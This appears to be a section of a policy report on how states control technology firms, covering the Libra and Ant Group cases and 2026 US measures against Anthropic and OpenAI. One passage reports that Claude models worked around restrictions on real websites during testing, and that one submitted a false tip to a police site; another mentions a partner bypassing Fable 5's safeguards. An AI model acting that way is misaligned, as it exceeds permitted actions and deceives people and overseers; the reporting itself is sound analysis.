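A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. A US licensing law could not stop Chinese developers from publishing, just as US export rules could not stop foreign companies from selling encryption.

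The most capable models are easier to control because training them takes enormous numbers of chips. Bullock and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch, which found that electricity and chip manufacturing are the most immediate limits on larger training runs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it used export controls against an American AI company, Anthropic.

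Control over chips does less to contain an ability that already exists. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months since 2012, according to research that Bullock and colleagues cite. If $C_0$ is the amount needed now, the amount needed after $t$ months is

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/8}.$$

A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in two years and about 156 in four, even if chips did not improve. Limits on chips can therefore delay the spread of an ability by a few years but are unlikely to prevent it. The amount of material needed for an atomic bomb has not fallen at anything like this rate.

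Chips still limit how much AI someone can run. A group that wanted a million AI agents working at once would need a data centre, which a government could find and shut down. But the overload that Hammond describes could come from a million people who each use AI to file one more lawsuit or tax appeal, mostly within the law. Controlling chips and data centres would do little to prevent that kind of overload, so government agencies would have to work faster.

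### Signs of overload and adaptation

Hammond expects the worst overload after 2031, so it is only weak evidence against him that courts and tax agencies still function in 2026. Some early signs of strain have appeared. In 2025, judges in the United States, Britain and elsewhere received legal filings that cited cases invented by chatbots. The filings wasted the courts' time, but the courts reprimanded or fined lawyers and kept working.

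The US tax agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025 because the government chose to shrink it, largely by encouraging employees to resign. AI accountants did not cause the loss, so it is not the decline Hammond predicted.

Political decisions of this kind may matter more than overload. Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, argues that the very rich men who control the largest technology companies need a strong and wealthy state because much of their wealth depends on it. In her view, they used the government department that Elon Musk led in 2025 to reshape public administration in their own interests. If she is right, a working government is in more danger of being captured than of gradually retreating.

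Agencies are adapting too, though unevenly. By 2023 the US government had listed more than 1,000 uses of AI. Bullock and colleagues found that most of them processed data or supported human decisions, and that none involved AI agents doing varied and complex work on their own. They also describe a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

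Buying a complete service from a technology company can be quicker than reforming an agency, and many governments may try to keep up this way. Their agencies could then handle more work but would depend on the company, as Indonesia's immigration service already depends on Amazon.

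## How governments stopped Libra and Ant Group

Governments can control money more easily than encryption, because a currency or a loan is of little use without banks and shops that accept it, and banks need licences. Two technology companies tested that control between 2019 and 2023. Facebook (now Meta) planned a currency, Libra, for its users around the world. Ant Group, which grew out of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, already ran the world's largest payment service and had lent to about 500 million people in a year.

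### Facebook's plan for a currency

Facebook announced Libra, a planned stablecoin, on 18 June 2019. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value steady by holding assets of equal worth, such as bank deposits and short-term government debt. An association of companies would run Libra. Facebook had 2.4 billion users, according to *Germany opposes Facebook’s Libra currency on grounds of State sovereignty* (Talmon, 2019). If each had held $100 in Libra, the association would have had $240 billion to invest.

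A central bank influences the economy by changing the cost of borrowing in its own currency, which works less well if people save and borrow in another. Within a month of Libra's announcement, Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, objected that issuing money is a core part of sovereignty. In September France and Germany declared that "no private entity can claim monetary power". In October the G7's finance ministers and central bankers agreed, in the *Chair's Statement on Stablecoins* (2019), that no global stablecoin should start until its sponsors had dealt with the risks.

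These statements had no legal force, but Libra would need licences from some of the same governments. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that regulators would not let Libra launch before the rules were settled (Fortune, 2019).

Libra's first visible setback was the loss of partners under political pressure. In October 2019 two US senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. In the letter to Visa, published by Schatz's office in *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*, they told the company to expect close scrutiny of "all payment activities", including those unrelated to Libra, if it went ahead. Within days all three companies and eBay had left, according to *Facebook’s Libra Coalition Craters* (Roberts and Hackett, 2019). PayPal had left before the senators wrote, so their letters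 were not the only cause. More than 20 partners stayed, including Uber, Lyft and Spotify, which had less to lose from angering payment regulators.

Because Libra needed a licence, regulators could then influence its design. In April 2020 the Libra Association published a revised plan that added coins tied to single currencies, strengthened the safeguards and gave up the goal of a "permissionless" system, in which anyone can help run the network without approval. The redesigned network would always have identifiable companies in charge, whereas a permissionless one might have become as hard to stop as encryption software.

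The project, by then renamed Diem, moved to the United States in May 2021. According to FINMA's *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021), its Swiss licence application was already at an advanced stage, but it withdrew because it now planned only a dollar coin for the American market. Diem (2021) named Silvergate, an American bank, as the coin's only issuer. A dollar coin threatened national currencies less than the original basket did, but the plan now depended on one bank and its supervisor.

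That supervisor, the Federal Reserve, ended the project by not committing to allow the coin. In the summer of 2021 its officials told Silvergate that they were uneasy and could give no such assurance, according to Baker, Hamilton and Kharif (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s stablecoin ambitions unravel with Diem sale talks*. Silvergate would not issue the coin without one. In November US financial agencies admitted that their existing powers had gaps, and asked Congress to let only insured banks issue stablecoins and to limit the issuers' ties to commercial companies (U.S. Treasury, *President’s Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Report and Recommendations on Stablecoins*, 2021). Diem sold its assets to Silvergate in January 2022, before Congress had passed any such law.

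In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, Levey (2022) wrote that a senior regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the US government had seen. Levey had an interest in praising the project, but if he was right, a better design would not have saved it, because officials objected to a company like Facebook issuing money at all. The agencies had warned about the economic power a technology company would have if all its users began transacting in its currency. In an October 2021 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2021), senators dwelt on Facebook's scandals and the harm its products did to teenagers.

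### Ant Group's payments and loans

Ant was already operating on the scale that Facebook had hoped for. In the year to June 2020, its app, Alipay, processed 118 trillion yuan (about $17 trillion) of payments within China (Caixin, *Ant’s IPO Filings Reveal Scope and Momentum of Fintech Giant’s Business*, 2020). This was more than China's annual output, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because payments count the same money each time it changes hands. Ant's planned share sale would have valued it at about $310 billion, more than any of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor, *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*, 2020).

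Loans brought in the largest part of Ant's revenue, but other institutions took most of the risk. Consumers owed 1.73 trillion yuan on loans Ant had arranged, and The Standard reported that 98% of this was either carried by partner banks or packaged for sale to investors. If borrowers failed to repay 5% of the money, the loss would be about 87 billion yuan, of which Ant would bear less than 2 billion. Draft rules that regulators published on 2 November 2020 would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. At 30%, Ant's share of the same loss would be about 26 billion yuan, more than its entire profit for the first half of that year.

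Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who controlled just over half of Ant's shares, criticised financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October. In Interconnected's translation, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a "seniors club" and accused banks of having a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He wanted lenders to judge borrowers by their data instead, as Ant did. He quoted President Xi Jinping twice in support, so he was attacking the regulators' methods, not the party's right to rule.

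Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) explains that regulators had summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, and that Ant had reported a change in the regulatory environment, so the company might no longer meet the conditions for listing. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) describes the move as a shock.

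The speech may have hardened officials' attitude, but they are unlikely to have written the new lending rules from scratch in nine days. Fear of a rich private rival may also have played a part, as in the political replacement effect. Still, the rules addressed a risk that bank supervisors anywhere would have recognised.

*Ant Group's Quiet Return* (Shi, 2026) describes the restructuring that followed. Ant had to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and meet minimum capital requirements. It moved its two main consumer-loan products into a subsidiary with its own capital. Ma gave up control, and his stake fell to 6.2%. In July 2023 the government fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan (about $1 billion). A share buyback that year valued the company at around $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

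### The cost to China's technology sector

The campaign soon spread to other platform companies. By July 2023, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com had together lost about $1.1 trillion in market value, according to the Inquirer's *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). Pandemic lockdowns and rising interest rates caused some of the loss.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, gives a better estimate of the damage to innovation. They compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not. After China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021, monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by about 23% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by about 17%. Early-stage funding fell most, which the researchers attribute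 to investors' uncertainty about which business models regulators would accept.

Chinese start-ups nevertheless raised a record $131 billion in 2021, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. Both findings can be true, because total investment can grow while some industries fall behind. Investors may also have moved money from the exposed industries to other industries, in which case the 23% gap overstates China's overall loss.

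The campaign doesn't seem to have helped smaller competitors either. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that it entrenched the dominant companies, and that government-backed funds and companies bought stakes as private investors withdrew.

### Speed and law in the two countries

| | Libra | Ant Group |
|---|---|---|
| Users when governments acted | None | More than 1 billion |
| First serious blow | Payment companies left four months after the announcement | The exchange halted the listing ten days after Ma's speech |
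| Time to the end of the case | 31 months from the announcement | 32 months from the halt to the fine |
| Legal basis | Existing powers over banks, without a formal ban | Listing rules, then new financial rules and a restructuring |
| Outcome | The association sold its assets and closed | Ant kept Alipay but lost its independence in lending |

China's party-led state acted much faster than the Americans but took as long to finish. It stopped Ant's share sale with one decision, but it took years to rebuild the lender, which worked with about 100 banks, without interrupting a billion people's payments.

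The Chinese and American actions also differed less in their legal basis than one might expect. The Shanghai exchange published its decision suspending Ant's listing and cited the articles it relied on, although the reason it gave was a change in conditions that regulators had themselves created. The Federal Reserve made no public ruling on Diem that anyone could challenge in court. The law did not allow American officials simply to order Facebook to stop, but they stopped the project by using their discretion over a single bank.

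The two systems differed more in how far the damage spread. Diem's failure cost its backers money, but other American companies went on issuing stablecoins. China's campaign changed what investors expected across dozens of industries. Blocking Libra may also have prevented an improvement in international payments, which the G7 itself called slow and expensive, but nobody knows whether Diem would have delivered one.

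### Stablecoins and AI companies after the crackdowns

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, allows companies other than banks to issue stablecoins if they obtain a licence and hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of coins. This is looser than the agencies' 2021 proposal, but a listed company whose main business is outside finance, such as Meta, needs the unanimous approval of a committee of senior financial officials. The law has sped up the adoption of stablecoins, according to *Are International Financial Institutions Doing Enough*, a paper on how they affect the global financial system.

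For the US government this is a fairly clear case of absorption, because issuers now have a reason to lend it money. Aldasoro, Frost and Ito point out in *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* that about 98% of the value of stablecoins is in dollars. They expect the coins to reinforce the existing ranking of currencies at first. Governments with weak currencies still face the danger that Scholz and others saw in Libra, but the currency replacing theirs would be the dollar. There is also some reason to suspect partial capture, since cryptocurrency companies wanted the law and had spent heavily on the 2024 US elections.

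Beijing kept tighter control over money. According to Shi, Ant was preparing to apply for a stablecoin licence in Hong Kong in October 2025 when Beijing issued a directive and the work stopped within days. Hong Kong granted its first licences in spring 2026, but Ant did not receive one.

At the same time, Chinese leaders wanted technology companies to invest again. In July 2023 the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contributions to innovation. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and a law to promote private business took effect in May. Ant moved into fields that the government favoured. It spent 35 billion yuan on AI research and development in 2025, 50% more than the year before, and released its models openly.

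China's controls on AI companies grew along with its encouragement of them. Beijing made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The government also restricted American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg story cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). New border rules that month let officials stop citizens from leaving if their illegal activities threatened national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving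 over national security* (2026).

Requiring engineers to get travel permits is an effective way to hold on to a company whose main asset is its engineers' knowledge. But it gives ambitious people a reason to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop.

### Why both companies were easy to stop

Neither Facebook nor Ant had any force of its own, and neither tried to replace a government. They needed licences, banks, courts and, in Ant's case, a stock exchange. Governments had developed bank supervision to deal with bankers, but it also worked against a social network and a payment app. This is modest evidence for the selection argument, because it shows that states can use some of their old skills against new challengers.

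Stablecoins that did not need an American bank were much harder to stop. The US Treasury acknowledged in 2021 that some of them were effectively outside regulators' reach. An offshore company issued the largest, Tether, which kept growing while Libra, by then renamed Diem, waited for permission. Libra was unusually easy to block because Facebook wanted to launch it lawfully, with well-known partners, and had a large business that governments could punish.

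Timing also mattered, because governments acted before anyone depended on Libra and so could stop it entirely. Regulators could not close Alipay without disrupting ordinary life in China, so they let it keep running but changed who controlled Ant and who bore the losses on its loans. If banks, hospitals and ministries already relied on a frontier AI company's models, its position would be closer to Ant's than to Libra's.

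AI companies also depend less than Libra did on acceptance by others. Libra's coin would have been worthless to its issuer if no bank or shop took it, but an AI model can write software or do research for its owner without anyone else's approval. Refusing the company a banking licence would not stop that work, so a government would have to rely on its control over chips and data centres.

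## The US government and the leading AI companies in 2026

Regulators stopped Libra before anyone used it. The US government could not do the same with AI in 2026, because its armed forces had been using Anthropic's Claude models in operations since 2024 and hundreds of millions of people used AI products. The Trump administration had also promised to stay out of the industry's way. Yet between March and July it excluded one leading company from military work, made that company withdraw its two best models for 19 days, and approved the first customers for another company's newest model. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" because it consisted of separate interventions without clear rules.

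### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

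Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, gives the dates of the steps that followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

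He relied on a 2018 procurement law that lets the government exclude suppliers who might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The measure also stopped other defence contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

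The Pentagon evidently could not replace Claude immediately, but it had other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The nawab of Bengal had no such alternative to the East India Company's soldiers. If just one company had been able to supply AI good enough for the Pentagon, Hegseth would have found it much harder to expel that company over its terms.

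Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In August the same court held that the designation before it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

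The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which dealt with the 2018 law, was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. In May one of the judges, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her colleague Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company.

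The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. By then the 180 days for removing Claude had long run out. A government that can act first and defend itself in court later has an advantage over a supplier, even when the government's legal case is weak.

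Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon, arguing that a company may turn down the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, a label that also lost the company business with other contractors. Neither side gave way on the terms of use, so Anthropic kept its prohibitions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon kept control of its operations.

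### The June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to an article in Just Security.

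He signed a similar order on 2 June. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to do two things within 60 days:

- They had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
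- They had to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developers would choose those partners together.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A second article in Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so, because Trump had invoked no statute that would support a permit system and courts would have quickly blocked one. Formally, a company could ignore the framework without penalty.

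### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while a few trusted organisations got Mythos 5 for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

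The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on export regulations that cover information as well as goods. Under these regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Officials can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation a new rule would need. They had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

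Whether the law reaches that far depends on what counts as the export.

| What the government might control | Whether export law covers it | Whom the control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Clearly, because they are the technology itself | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, since the weights never leave its servers |
| Answers that could help a cyberattack | Arguably | Foreign users who get past the safeguards |
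| Any use of the model over the internet | Doubtful | All foreign users |

Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. Anthropic complied, so no court settled the question.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique exposed only a few minor flaws. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every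 model it tested could reproduce the most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Those models included Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

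On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic conceded most points. It agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on the release of future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The government also had reason to settle, because a long ban could have weakened confidence in the whole American AI industry.

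In the 1990s, export rules failed to stop the spread of encryption because hundreds of foreign companies could supply it. Fable 5, by contrast, ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled directly or through its cloud partners, so a single letter was enough to shut it off worldwide.

### OpenAI's limited release and the September accord

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 government-approved companies.

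According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch.

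Nobody cited a law that required OpenAI to comply with the government's request. The company said that cooperating was the quickest way to a full release, and it wanted a say in the new testing framework. It had also seen the government shut down a competitor's best product without warning two weeks earlier, so the request did not need to mention export controls to be persuasive.

The next agreement looked friendlier, with Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announcing voluntary safety standards together at the White House on 29 September. The commitments included independent audits and protections against AI systems accessing computers without authorisation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety, and he backed building data centres quickly despite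 local opposition.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the commitments, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic attended the meeting, four days after losing in the appeals court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the commitments binding but did not yet have any legal means of enforcing them.

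Officials reportedly finished the testing framework from the June order in early August, but it remained secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

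### Bargaining under threat

| Measure | Lever | Legal basis | Speed | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March | Military contracts | 2018 procurement law, upheld on appeal; another court rejected a second designation | One week from ultimatum to decision | Neither |
| Executive order, 2 June | An invitation to share models early | No statute cited | 60 days to design the framework | The government, which shortened the review |
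| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export licences | Probably export regulations; untested in court | Hours to impose, 18 days to lift | Mostly Anthropic |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | A request, after Anthropic's example | None cited | 12 days until approval for a broad launch | OpenAI |
| White House accord, 29 September | Public commitments | None; voluntary | No deadline reported | Both, since the companies accepted audits and the government accepted self-policing |

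The government and the companies mostly bargained, although the government could shut down the companies' products. It temporarily blocked particular uses and releases, but did not try to stop any of the companies from training better models. It also absorbed some of Anthropic's resources, since the company agreed to provide staff and computing power for government testing. The Pentagon had tried to absorb Anthropic's technology by contract and expelled the company when they could not agree on terms.

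The government could immediately threaten a company's sales. The companies had models that agencies wanted to use, experts the government needed for testing, and a technical lead over China that officials did not want to lose. The companies' money gave them further influence, but even without it the government had reasons to settle quickly.

This gives some support to the selection argument. Within days, officials used laws written for suspect suppliers and chip exports against AI companies, much as bank supervisors had used old powers against Libra. But selection also requires a trait to persist, and the government's methods in 2026 depended heavily on the officials in office at the time. An unpublished framework and a few private understandings could easily disappear with the next administration. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similar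 point in calling for legislation that would also bind future presidents.

### How much the government could see

The government depended on companies to find out what their models could do. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, but Amazon's researchers found the technique that alarmed officials. Anthropic then promised to lend staff and a "significant compute allocation" to the government for future tests.

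Bank supervisors also rely on records that banks produce, but they can legally demand those records and punish a bank for falsifying them. The June order gives American officials no comparable powers over AI developers. Officials could penalise a company severely once they were worried, as they did with export controls, but they might never learn of a problem that a company had missed or chosen not to report.

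AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, exposed this weakness in a small way. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. This happened while Anthropic's staff were testing the models or using them for internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

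In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But for about two months nobody told the police where it had come from, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

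None of this gave Anthropic any power over the agencies, but it is worrying that they learned from the company what had happened on their own websites. If someone had directed an agent to enter those sites and hide its entry, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded from recent incidents of this kind that voluntary company reports were not enough, and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate.

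The government's ability to intervene against AI companies is limited by what it knows about them. The Commerce Department could turn off Fable 5 because Anthropic had announced it and sold it openly. It would have had much more trouble acting against a model that a company used only internally and had not disclosed.

### How rivalry with China limits control

Competition with China gave the administration reasons both to control the companies and to leave them alone. The administration feared that Chinese and Russian military or intelligence agencies would misuse the best American models, and the CIA director compared those models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. But it also feared that controls would help Chinese companies catch up. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models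 abroad.

If American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, a review that delays a new model's release by 90 days would use up half of that lead, while a 30-day delay would use up a sixth. The developer could keep working on its next model during the review, so its lead in research would shrink less than its lead in the market. A short review therefore does less harm than the companies sometimes imply when they complain, as long as it is short in practice and they know in advance when it will end.

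An abrupt shutdown gives foreign customers a reason to change suppliers that a scheduled review does not. Some European lawmakers called the American power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needed its own AI. If foreign customers switch, the US government loses influence over them as well as the export income. American software companies also warned of lost foreign sales when they opposed encryption rules in the 1990s, but this time customers had already seen the product shut down.

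Controls based on nationality could also drive away the people who build the models. Rozenshtein points out that such controls might bar some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous flaw, and that in the long run they would make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad. China, by contrast, restricts travel to stop its own AI specialists from leaving.

The US government has much less control over models whose weights anyone can download. In July, amid talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models, much of the industry signed an open letter against limits on open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organised the letter and that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, while Anthropic did not sign.

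Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks from open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and say that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They still think the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they believe China and European states do. That would reduce the risk from American companies, but people could still download a Chinese model with the same abilities.

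### What might come next

Several writers had expected something like the events of 2026. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that, as security worries increased, the US government would gain control of the AI companies through a growing set of measures short of ownership, rather than take them over in a new Manhattan Project. They expected full nationalisation only as a last resort.

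The prediction has held up well so far, since the government used contracts, export law and informal pressure and left the companies in private hands. It fits the rise and fall of that pressure less well. Within four months of withdrawing Fable 5 from the market, the administration had restored it and let the industry write much of its own supervision into the September accord. But Cheng and Katzke were describing a trend over many years, which one year of reversals does not refute.

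A full public takeover of the AI companies would settle who controls the models, which is its main attraction for people who think the models are becoming weapons. Atomic energy is an imperfect precedent, because the US government had built the nuclear plants itself. It would have to take the AI companies from their shareholders, and the Constitution would require it to pay them fair compensation. It would also have to keep the researchers, because a model that nobody improves soon falls behind. Public ownership would also give a single administration direct control over the most capable AI in the country, which is dangerous if courts and Congress cannot supervise its use.

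Opponents of government control worry about that concentration of power as well as lost innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new technologies without prior approval and has governments deal with harms as they appear. The James Madison Institute applies a similar view to AI testing. It argues that if a company needs the White House's approval before it can earn money from a new model, the White House can demand concessions, which might at first concern safety but eventually extend to what the model is allowed to say.

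Waiting for harms to appear before regulating is risky because some of them could be very large. A model that helped attackers shut down a power grid would cause damage before regulators could respond. Partly for this reason, some of the companies do not oppose licensing. Shortly before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment found to pose "unacceptable risks", provided the law guarded against political favouritism.

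Others think licensing already exists and object mainly to its form. On the day that OpenAI limited its release, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order had turned into compulsory preapproval. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the later analysis for Lawfare, a website on national security law, makes this case most fully. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system. But he argues that developers would reasonably conclude that they needed permission, because the government had removed one company's models, approved another's customers and then its full launch, and kept the criteria secret.

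"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, though the term may overstate how settled the system is. A real licence has published conditions and lasts for a known period, and OpenAI and Anthropic had neither assurance. An ordinary licensing system would in some ways have given them more freedom.

Conner gives examples of abuse that secrecy could hide. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" but refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that it did either, but under secret rules the public and a rejected company might never find out.

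He wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with compulsory disclosure, a right to go to court and a power for Congress to overrule the decision. Members of Congress have introduced two early attempts at such a law, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A law like this would limit officials who wanted to misuse their control over AI companies. It would also let later governments restrict dangerous models without relying on a company's cooperation or a doubtful reading of export law.

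## The AI industry's money and the state's dependence on it

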